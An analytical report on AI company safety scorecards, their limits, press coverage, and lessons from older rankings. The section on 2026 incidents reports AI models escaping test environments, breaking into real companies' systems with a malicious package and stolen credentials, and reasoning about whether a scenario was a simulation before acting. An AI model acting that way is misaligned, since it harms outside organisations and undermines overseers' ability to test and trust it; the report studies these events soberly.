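| Harm | Lawsuits and incidents involving its products | Harm also depends on how many people use the product, and on luck |

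SaferAI's rubric scores only promises, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure. FLI's index covers both and more, but only one of its 37 indicators, the one on major safety incidents, mainly records harm from a company's products. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in its domain equally, that indicator would make up 1.9% of the overall score.

### Promises and practice

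Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's scores may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed commitments and doesn't keep them. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which has happened. The researchers argue that a low score is still informative, because a company should be willing to publish the practices they look for.

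Grok 4 is their example of a broken commitment. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model in July 2025, about six weeks before publishing a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final framework in August 2025. Someone who scored only the final text could mark xAI down for vague thresholds, but wouldn't see that Grok 4 had already exceeded the earlier ones.

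Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. Anthropic told FLI that it had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content), according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At least eight of those months must have passed before FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic may have answered the survey honestly, but a reviewer would still have had no way to know about the gap.

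A company that answers a question candidly can attract criticism that its silent competitors avoid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute (FLI) how its external testing relates to its internal use of models. It said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and FLI now recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, so the criticism alone is a poor guide to which company is more careful. Candour doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI overall, though, since FLI says it leads on risk assessment.

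### What evaluators find inside the companies

Evaluators with access to internal information can check some of what scorecard makers take on trust. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

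In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

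METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't directly contradict the August report's figure, because METR compared the pace of progress with the previous year's, whereas Anthropic compared research with and without AI help. METR's criticism is stronger evidence that the report would have given outsiders the wrong impression.

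FLI's July panel had given Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade any company received in any domain. METR's finding suggests that even the most open company can publish a misleading account of something important. The finding doesn't show that the grade was wrong relative to the other companies' grades, because METR has not published a similar check of those companies' risk reports. Anthropic's openness to METR is also a reason to give it credit.

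Evaluators with inside access also face limits. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it receives model access and usage credits from the companies. An evaluator that depends on companies for voluntary access may be reluctant to lose it.

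### Practice and harm

Even when we know what a company does, we can't tell from that alone how much harm results. FLI's grades for current harms rest partly on safety benchmarks, which mostly measure how models respond to prepared prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only risks the designers had already defined, and 79% reduced safety to pass-or-fail rates.

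They illustrate the problem with AIR-Bench, one of the benchmarks FLI uses, and an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. They multiply the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up about 0.05% of real requests. It would be expected to fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 real requests (0.022 × 0.0005). It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93% of real requests, so the expected frequency there is about one in 110. (Yu and colleagues report a lower figure for sexual content, but it doesn't follow from their formula.) The refusal rates differ by only 13 points, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. Frequency doesn't measure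 harm either, since one dangerous answer to a suicidal user can matter more than many sexual ones.

Companies can also keep their promises and still contribute to harm. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) discusses Anthropic's reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use wouldn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for FLI's index, objects that Anthropic's limits cover types of use and not outcomes. Under a rubric that checks whether a company follows its own rules, Anthropic would lose no points for this.

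FLI's panel took military work into account and still gave Anthropic the best grade for current harms, a B-. Reviewers had to weigh good benchmark results against a disputed role in many deaths, with no obviously correct way to do so. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A company can therefore earn a higher grade through real differences in practice that have little effect on those risks.

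### The incidents of 2026

The July grades can also be checked against events after 3 June, which reviewers couldn't have known about. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

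The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

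Meta and Google had incidents too. CNN reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

These four companies are also the top four on FLI's index. Subtracting points for each disclosed incident would favour companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, about which FLI's reviewers found little to assess. A company that runs few dangerous tests has few opportunities for this kind of accident, and one that doesn't check its records won't find any. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

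disclosed incidents = tests run × incident rate × share found × share disclosed

Suppose companies A and B each run 100,000 tests. Company A has four incidents and finds and discloses all of them. Company B has 20 but checks only a tenth of its records, so it finds and discloses two. Judged by disclosed incidents, B looks twice as safe as A, although its actual incident rate is five times as high.

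The number of incidents Anthropic found depended on which transcripts it searched. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The review missed some transcripts, and when Anthropic scanned those in August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, the public might never have heard of these incidents.

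The incidents are also not fully independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside contractor, and one faulty setup can cause several of them. A company with a different contractor might have avoided them by luck.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. After a longer analysis, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. A scorecard published in early August would have relied on the milder July account.

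Punishing such disclosures could discourage companies from looking for problems. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered the August risk report a moderately positive sign despite the problems it revealed, partly because Anthropic didn't have to disclose them. His view depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst ones. Outsiders can't easily check that, so disclosure deserves some credit, but the problems disclosed should still count.

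The incidents are relevant to one of FLI's judgements. The July panel credited Anthropic with solid tests for misalignment, yet Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. At least two of the incidents happened before FLI's cutoff for evidence. Anthropic's tests may still have been better than its competitors', but they weren't good enough to predict this behaviour.

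A fairer comparison would put every company's models through the same situation. In Anthropic's simulation of parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to the real world, because the newer models said they were in a simulation before causing harm. Even so, a scorecard could use such a test without relying on companies to report their own accidents.

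Outside testers can also find incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in tests the institute ran after deliberately giving the model internet access. If the institute ran the same tests on every leading model, differences in companies' candour would matter much less.

### A preparedness ranking meets a pandemic

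Nobody has yet been able to test an AI scorecard against a large disaster. The best-known test of a similar ranking involved the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and New Zealand 35th with 54.0.

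COVID-19 arrived within months, and in 2020 the United States and Britain recorded very high death tolls while New Zealand recorded few deaths. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well OECD countries responded. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to record more cases and deaths.

Recorded deaths are a poor basis for this comparison. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and to have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19. They also tend to have better testing and death records, so they counted more of their deaths. The same thing happens with AI incidents, where good monitoring makes the outcome look worse.

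Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems. They compared estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) with what each country's age structure would predict. After they also adjusted for income, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped develop the index, so they had an interest in the result. But they also reported that the finding did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization and The Economist, which rely more heavily on reported deaths.

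Even after adjustment, index scores don't always track outcomes. In The Lancet, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries, adjusting for age and other factors, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people had more trust in government and in each other. Laboratories and plans may help less if people don't follow public health advice.

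The early finding that preparedness was associated with more deaths was probably misleading, and the evidence doesn't show that preparedness was useless. But there is also no convincing evidence that the index predicted much. Defenders of the index argued that the United States had strong capacities and failed to use them. That may be true, but a ranking is of limited help in predicting how a country will do if it can't account for whether the country will use its capacities.

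AI scorecards would be even harder to test this way. They have no equivalent of excess deaths, which researchers can estimate even where official records are bad. They also cover few companies. With 195 countries, a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with FLI's nine companies, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7.

### Publishers' interests

FLI campaigns on the issues it grades. It organised the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, and one indicator in its index is whether companies endorsed that statement. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter with support from a broad coalition, and doesn't mention FLI's role. Stuart Russell, who has served on every panel, signed the statement. Companies also get credit on another indicator for answering FLI's survey.

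These two indicators would together make up 3.3% of the overall score if reviewers weighted their domain equally, or about 0.13 points on a scale where an A is 4.0. They can't explain much of the order at the top, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no endorsement from the corporate leadership of any of them.

Z.ai ranks fifth, only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, which could easily explain the gap. Rewarding survey answers is defensible because they give reviewers evidence about matters that companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing, but it is harder to justify rewarding support for FLI's own campaign in a measure of safety practices. FLI should at least have told its reviewers who organised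 the statement.

Some reviewers are also advocates. Sneha Revanur's group Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", by which it seems to mean mainly financial ties to companies. But FLI asks its panel to grade companies' lobbying, and someone who campaigns for a law may find it hard to fairly judge a company that lobbies against it. Advocates often know the companies' records well, though, so excluding them would deprive the panel of that knowledge.

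Yi Zeng leads the group behind the Global Index for AI Safety, which reused FLI's 2024 grades. He wasn't on FLI's review panel then, but if his group reuses newer grades, its country ranking will partly reflect his opinions of companies. He also directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance while grading Chinese companies. FLI could help readers judge such connections by publishing a declaration of interests for each reviewer and listing which companies each one graded, without revealing their individual grades.

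FLI's main safeguards are to average several reviewers' grades, match reviewers to domains they know and publish the evidence they saw. None of these corrects for opinions that most of the panel shares. Several reviewers work on severe risks from advanced AI, and people who consider those risks remote might choose different indicators and give different grades.

SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, then ranked G42 third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. A framework written with SaferAI's help was likely to contain what SaferAI looks for. G42 may have received good advice if SaferAI's criteria are good, but otherwise the score mostly shows that G42 and SaferAI have similar ideas about what a framework should say.

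Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in a footnote. They reviewed each other's scores and published their reasons, so a sceptic can check how G42 earned its points. This is a stronger safeguard than confidential grades. SaferAI could improve on it by having someone outside the organisation score G42, especially since a drop of just over three points would put G42 behind Meta.

### Open models and Chinese companies

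Mistral told AFP that FLI's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that he was disappointed that Mistral came last, and that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

The objection has some force, because one of FLI's indicators is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, and prevention is very hard once customers have their own copy. But the low mark may be accurate, since open release does make misuse harder to prevent. Open release also lets independent researchers study the model without the company's permission, and the index gives little explicit credit for this benefit.

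Openness explains only a small part of Mistral's F grade. The company still hasn't published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit, and FLI found no published whistleblowing policy. An open developer can write both documents as easily as a closed one.

The four companies at the top are American and keep their best models closed, while the Chinese companies and Mistral are all in the bottom five. Tegmark and Nong warned Krishan against drawing a simple conclusion from this, because xAI, a closed American company, scores close to DeepSeek, an open Chinese one. Tegmark said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been doing this longest, but declined to speculate about which. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

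Chinese companies could also lose points because the index rewards voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that such commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies may respond more to draft laws and government standards. It therefore gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and leaves the judgement to them. Another indicator covers reporting under a G7 scheme, and FLI notes that Chinese companies didn't submit reports because they aren't based in a G7 country.

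This probably helps the Chinese companies. FLI says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. That may not matter for outcomes, since a safeguard required by law can protect people as well as a voluntary one. But FLI found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the most severe risks from advanced AI, so the law can't make up for everything the companies don't do voluntarily.

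Benchmarks offer a partial check on both objections, because outsiders can run the same tests on any company's model without relying on the company's documents. FLI reports that Mistral and DeepSeek did significantly worse than the other companies on these tests, while Alibaba Cloud did better than one reviewer expected. Benchmarks may also be biased, but these results suggest that Mistral's and DeepSeek's low grades reflect more than their documentation, and that a company can avoid poor results even if it is Chinese or makes open models.

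## How grades reach the press and the public

News coverage of the July 2026 index included its main results but few of the reasons to doubt them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the index on 7 July, and by 9 July outlets in the United States, Brazil and South Korea had covered it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its results at several lengths. The full report is at least 120 pages long, with the scorecard on page 2 and the limitations on page 14. A two-page version covers the scorecard, key findings and method. The web page for the index opens with the scorecard, explains the method and gives the evidence cutoff of 3 June, but has no section on limitations. A journalist could write an accurate story from that page without learning that FLI can't verify what companies say about themselves.

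### What each outlet kept

The table compares four versions of the story. The WBUR row covers only the text that accompanied a radio interview on *Here & Now*, a programme that NPR stations carry.

| Outlet | How FLI made the grades | Limits of the grades | FLI's campaigning | A critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Reviewers, indicators, evidence, survey | Only that the evidence is largely public | Yes | Mistral |
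| AFP, carried by NDTV | Reviewers, categories, evidence | No | No | Mistral |
| WBUR | No | No | No | No |
| eWeek | Reviewers, indicators, evidence, averaging | Yes | No | No |

Axios gave the fullest account. It reported that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. It also included Mistral's explanation of its objection. Mistral argued that customers of open models can build in the controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of such models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. In the AFP story on NDTV, Mistral objects only that the framework doesn't suit its approach, which gives readers little basis for judging the objection.

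eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) came out a month later, for people who buy software for companies. It was the most careful about what the grades mean. It warned that they are "not certifications" of how safely a model performs in use, and advised buyers to ask for current test results and incident procedures. But it didn't mention that FLI campaigns for AI regulation. FLI had launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI rules in February 2026, five months before it released the index. A campaigner can still grade fairly, but a buyer would probably want to know.

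The text of WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) is four sentences long, plus a note on where it first appeared. It describes the index as a "third-party review". The phrase is accurate in that FLI isn't one of the companies, but readers could take it to mean a neutral auditor. The interview itself may have covered more.

None of the four mentioned FLI's admission that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. eWeek came closest, noting that the grades don't come from an independent audit.

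Of eight July and August headlines from different outlets, only eWeek's includes a letter grade. Axios and WBUR led with companies weakening their safety pledges, and most of the others led with safety falling behind. Axios and WBUR chose sensibly, because anyone can check their claim by comparing a company's old and new frameworks, whereas nobody outside FLI can check a grade. None of the four outlets in the table reported OpenAI's drop from C+ to C, which was fortunate because the drop came from a change of 0.03 points.

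AFP overstated one result when it reported that all nine companies are failing on existential threats. Although FLI's reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", the top three companies got a D or D+ in that domain, which are very poor but not failing grades.

### How one story becomes many

AFP also swapped two ranks. Its story lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but FLI ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. This contradicts the story's own second paragraph, which correctly lists xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral.

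The same mistake appears in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, published by eNCA in South Africa, so it almost certainly came from AFP. NDTV states that its staff did not edit the text. In Vietnam, Thanh Hà reworded the story for the newspaper Lao Động as *Global AI accelerates, safety factors are not keeping up*, which kept both the correct paragraph and the wrong ranks. AFP printed a letter grade only for Anthropic. If it had printed the others, an editor might have noticed that the company ranked fifth had an F while the company ranked sixth had a D-.

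AFP's story also ran in Brazil on the day of the release, as Estado de Minas' *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026). Axios' reporting also spread, but less directly. WBUR's guest was Ina Fried, Axios' chief technology correspondent, and WKNO, a station in Memphis, carried the same item on its site as *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). In South Korea, 민 (2026) credited Axios for the quotation from FLI chair Max Tegmark in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, an article for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

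Excluding duplicates on station websites, there are nine items, including eWeek's and a newsletter by the journalist Nihal Krishan. Four republish or rework AFP's text, and three involve Axios. The number of outlets covering an index is therefore a poor guide to how many journalists have examined it.

### From press release to headline

Press coverage can follow a publisher's wording closely, as it did with the previous edition. Cumming (2025) wrote in FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that companies' practices "fall far short of emerging global standards". Reuters quoted the phrase in the first sentence of its story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). The release doesn't identify these standards, and the headline dropped "emerging", which makes them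 sound more settled than they were.

Euronews (2025) instead opened by reporting that companies were failing to meet their own safety commitments, which is closer to the title of FLI's release. The release made both accusations, but they are different. A company that promises little can keep every promise and still fall short of a global standard. Breaking some promises also doesn't make a company less careful than its competitors, since it may have promised much more than they did.

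The release also contained good news, such as small improvements in risk assessment and five companies answering the survey. Neither appeared in the Reuters headline or the opening of Euronews' story. Such omissions are normal in news, but people who read only the top of a story get a harsher picture than FLI's press office gave.

### What makes a grade easy to use

Scorecards and national indices share several features that suit journalists. The table shows where they appear in FLI's index and in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

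| Feature | FLI's index | Stanford's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scale | American school grades | Ranks, and points out of 100 |
| Expert authority | Seven named reviewers | The university's name |
| Winner and losers | Anthropic first, Mistral last | United States first of 36 countries |
| Regular editions | About every six months | About once a year recently |
| Official competition | No comparable government grades for companies | Official bodies also rank countries |

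School grades need almost no explanation, at least in the United States. FLI's scorecard links to Wikipedia's article on American grading for readers elsewhere. Kulp joked in the Tech Brew article *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that companies wouldn't want to stick this report card on the fridge. Krishan called Anthropic the best student in the class.

The comparison with school can also mislead. A C+ at school usually means that several classmates did better, but in FLI's index it is the highest grade any company received, because reviewers grade against a fixed standard that no company comes close to meeting. People can therefore describe the same C+ very differently. eWeek reported that no major company did better than a C+, while Krishan introduced Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts".

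Krishan's version goes well beyond the index, which graded nine companies chosen mainly because their models are among the most capable. A company that builds only small, specialised models might be much safer than any of them. Krishan used the line to set up a criticism of Anthropic's military work, but a reader could easily remember only that line. In 2024, TIME similarly counted Anthropic among the industry's "safest players" when the company's grade was a C.

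**Expert names** get a lot of space in FLI's materials. FLI gives the panel a full page before the report's introduction, and mentions that over 1,500 universities use Stuart Russell's textbook and that Sharon Li was on a Forbes list of people under 30. These credentials are a reason to take the panel seriously. But individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether Russell, for example, graded companies' whistleblowing policies, and his name adds authority to grades he may not have given.

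News outlets differed in how they identified the panel members. TIME named Yoshua Bengio as a panel member and quoted his view that such indices can encourage competitors to adopt more responsible practices. AFP mentioned only "seven researchers and governance experts". Seoul Shinmun quoted Russell as a Berkeley professor criticising the companies but didn't mention that he was one of the graders, so readers could have taken him for an outside expert who agreed with the index.

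Naming a winner and some losers gives each region its own story. One of FLI's key findings is that the United States, China and Europe each have one failing company, and Axios repeated it near the top of its article. Another is that Europe leads on regulation while its top AI company, Mistral, came "dead last". Mistral was the only European company on the list, so its result stood for the whole region.

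Changes in rank also attract press coverage. Axios, AFP and Seoul Shinmun all reported that Meta had risen or that xAI had fallen. But a change in rank doesn't show how much a score changed. In December 2025, xAI, Z.ai and Meta were in fourth, fifth and sixth place with 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10 points, so Meta could have moved up two places by gaining 0.08 points if the other two scores had stayed the same. It actually gained 0.22, which is a real improvement by the index's own measure.

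National rankings give even more readers a local story, since each country's press can report its own place. An Indian outlet put India's third place on Stanford's tool in its headline, Philippine outlets did the same with their country's rise on Oxford Insights' index, and politicians also quote such ranks.

**Regular editions** give reporters a reason to return to the subject. FLI's web page lists six outlets that covered the first edition, and 11 for each of the two editions in 2025, including The New York Times and The Economist. FLI chose the outlets and ended each list with "and more", so the lists show that major outlets cover the index but not how much coverage grew. Tegmark told Kulp that, without government standards, the industry had begun to take the regular editions more seriously.

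Even a frequently updated index goes out of date quickly. In late July, Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a newsletter for more than 60,000 subscribers, led with an OpenAI model breaking out of its test environment and hacking another company. Further down, it reported that OpenAI was among the three companies that "stay on top" of the safety index. Both reports were accurate because evidence collection for the index had ended weeks before the incident, but the newsletter didn't mention the cutoff.

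Company scorecards benefit more than national indices from having **little official competition**. FLI's index has private alternatives, but some are harder to quote. eWeek mentions an April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, that compared four of the same companies with recommended risk-management practices and, in eWeek's summary, found "varying levels of alignment". Few people would repeat that phrase, though it may describe the companies more fairly than a C+ does.

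### Do companies advertise their rank?

Anthropic has come first in all four editions but has never scored above a C+. It could truthfully advertise its rank without mentioning its grade. It didn't respond to requests for comment from TIME on the first edition or from Reuters on the December 2025 edition (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*).

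OpenAI, which came second in December, replied to Reuters with a statement that, as quoted, described its investment in safety research and its "rigorous" testing but didn't mention its rank. Google DeepMind's reply was just as general. Companies may avoid boasting about their rank because that would prompt people to look up their grade. Reporters had also asked about studies that criticised the whole industry, so celebrating a rank would have been awkward. Companies may say something quite different to customers or investors.

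If ranks help companies commercially, they most likely do so through business customers. eWeek told its readers that the index is more useful for comparing suppliers' governance than for comparing their products. A purchasing team that follows this advice might ask a low-ranked supplier harder questions or drop it from a shortlist. Dropping a supplier because of its rank would put a lot of weight on differences that are sometimes tiny.

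### From coverage to opinion

Coverage shows that journalists find grades useful, but not that readers notice them, believe them or change their minds about a company. It also doesn't show that letters persuade people more than decimals, that famous reviewers make the grades more credible, or that readers understand that FLI grades companies and not chatbots. These claims are all plausible, but supporting them would take evidence from readers.

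Comparing FLI's editions can't separate the effects of these features either, because every edition has had letter grades, named experts, a winner and losers. If people trust Anthropic more than xAI, the index might be one cause, but so might Anthropic's own publicity or people's opinions of Elon Musk.

A randomised experiment could do better. Researchers could show people the same facts about a company with a letter grade, a decimal score, a rank or no score, and name the reviewers in half of the versions. They could then ask how much people trust the company and what they think the grade measures. With eight versions, an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between any two (a fifth of a standard deviation) would require about 390 people per version, or roughly 3,100 in total. One version should include FLI's statement that it can't verify companies' claims, because the effect of omitting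 it probably matters most for judging the July coverage.

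## What older rankings show about changing behaviour

There is little causal evidence about AI rankings, so the best guide to their likely effects is research on older rankings in other fields. Governments have passed laws after bad ratings on human trafficking, and companies have cut toxic emissions after bad environmental ratings. Several of these ratings were influential even though experts doubted their accuracy. There is better evidence that ratings change rules and disclosure than that they change outcomes.

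The older country rankings are fairly close precedents for the national AI indices. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) found that AI rankings take most of their data, and many of their concepts, from existing rankings of economic competitiveness. Ratings of firms' environmental performance are a closer comparison for company scorecards.

### How a score can lead to a change

A score has no force of its own. It works through people whose opinion, votes or money matter to whoever is being rated. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, describe several ways this can happen to a government:

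- Reputation among peers: a minister may want to avoid embarrassment over a policy they are personally responsible for.
- Domestic pressure: newspapers, campaigners and opposition politicians can use a bad rating against the government. In 2004 the Honduran newspaper El Heraldo cited the country's middling trafficking rating when it called for better policies.
- Investors and donors: a publisher with no money can still affect who gets it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, chose which countries to fund using 17 indicators from other organisations.
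- Officials inside the government: the rating gives them a reason to collect data, and advice on what would raise the score. Before the United States began rating countries on trafficking, most governments did not systematically gather or share information about it.

Ratings can influence companies in the same ways they influence governments, with customers and staff in place of voters. Kelley and Simmons expect a rating to have more influence if its publisher has high status, it compares countries directly and it draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They leave open whether a private publisher's ratings can have as much influence as a government's.

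### Changes in laws and regulations

The US State Department has rated other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

Kelley and Simmons tested whether these ratings led countries to criminalise all forms of human trafficking. Their main models cover up to 160 countries between 2000 and 2011, of which 107 passed such a law. They estimated how likely a country without the law was to pass it in a given year, allowing for its civil liberties, the share of women in its parliament, its neighbours' laws and whether it had ratified the United Nations' trafficking protocol.

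Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass the law as countries not in it. If an unrated country had a 3% chance of passing the law in a given year, a similar rated country would have a chance of about 11%. The effect also depended on the rating.

| Rating | Likelihood of passing the law, compared with an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
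| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The figures for Tier 2 are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The watch list is only one step below Tier 2, but countries on it were over two and a half times as likely to act. A country's first drop to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing the law in the third year afterwards. There was no clear effect in the first year, which makes sense because legislation takes time.

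Fear of losing American aid doesn't seem to explain much of this. According to Good Authority, countries in Tier 3 can face sanctions, but the United States typically waives them unless it is already sanctioning the country for something else. Kelley and Simmons found that being in the report made a difference even for countries that received no American aid, while aid had little effect on countries outside the report. Still, governments can't be sure of a waiver, so the threat may have had some effect.

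The results could also be misleading if the State Department gave bad ratings to countries that were about to act anyway. This seems unlikely, because the countries with bad ratings tended to be less democratic and more corrupt, which should have made them slower to pass the law. But they were more likely to have ratified the UN protocol, and Kelley and Simmons acknowledge their statistics can't prove causation. American embassies were also gathering information and talking to officials in these countries. A private publisher couldn't provide that kind of attention, so its ratings would probably have a smaller effect.

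The study measured a change in law. Fewer than 10% of countries had criminalised trafficking when the ratings began, and about 70% had by the early 2010s. But these laws do little for victims if they aren't enforced.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking also targeted rules, rewarding countries for making it quicker and cheaper to start and run a business. In 2006, the Bank first ranked every country it covered. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries, before and after that year.

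Regulations were already getting lighter before 2006. After allowing for that trend, the number of procedures fell by a further 2% and the cost by 5%. The time needed and the minimum capital showed no clear break from the trend. If the effects on procedures and cost lasted, they would grow to about 9% and 15% over several years, because in the model, most of each year's level carries over into the next.

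This is fairly weak evidence. Neither effect is significant at the 5% level, and because the Bank ranked all the countries at once, there is no unranked group to compare them with. Anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. But the Bank had published the underlying data for several years before it introduced the full ranking, so some countries may have responded early, which would make the break in 2006 smaller than the ranking's full effect.

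Officials' actions are more convincing evidence. By 2015, about 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. The countries with committees rose by an average of 11 places, while the others fell by 13. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests they chose reforms partly for their effect on the ranking. The committees' start dates are unknown, so some of the difference may be because governments that already wanted to reform were more likely to set one up.

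In India, several routes worked together. While campaigning to become prime minister, Narendra Modi attacked the governing party over India's low rank. In office, he set a target of 50th place and later 30th, up from 130th. A government department drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and the central government began ranking India's own states. His finance minister then used Bihar's 21st place against the state's chief minister before an election. India later rose 30 places in one year, to 100th. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

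Modi also believed that a better rank would attract investors. Doshi and colleagues tested this idea with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All saw the same four economic facts about an unnamed country based on India. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th on Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank. All the participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

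| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th, compared with 130th | 1.13 points higher |
| No rank, compared with 130th | 0.98 points higher |
| Ranked 30th, compared with no rank | 0.15 points higher, not significant |

A bad rank therefore hurt the country, but a good one did little for it. Real investors know much more about a country than four facts and a rank, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller. Still, a government that sees these results has reason to worry about ranking near the bottom.

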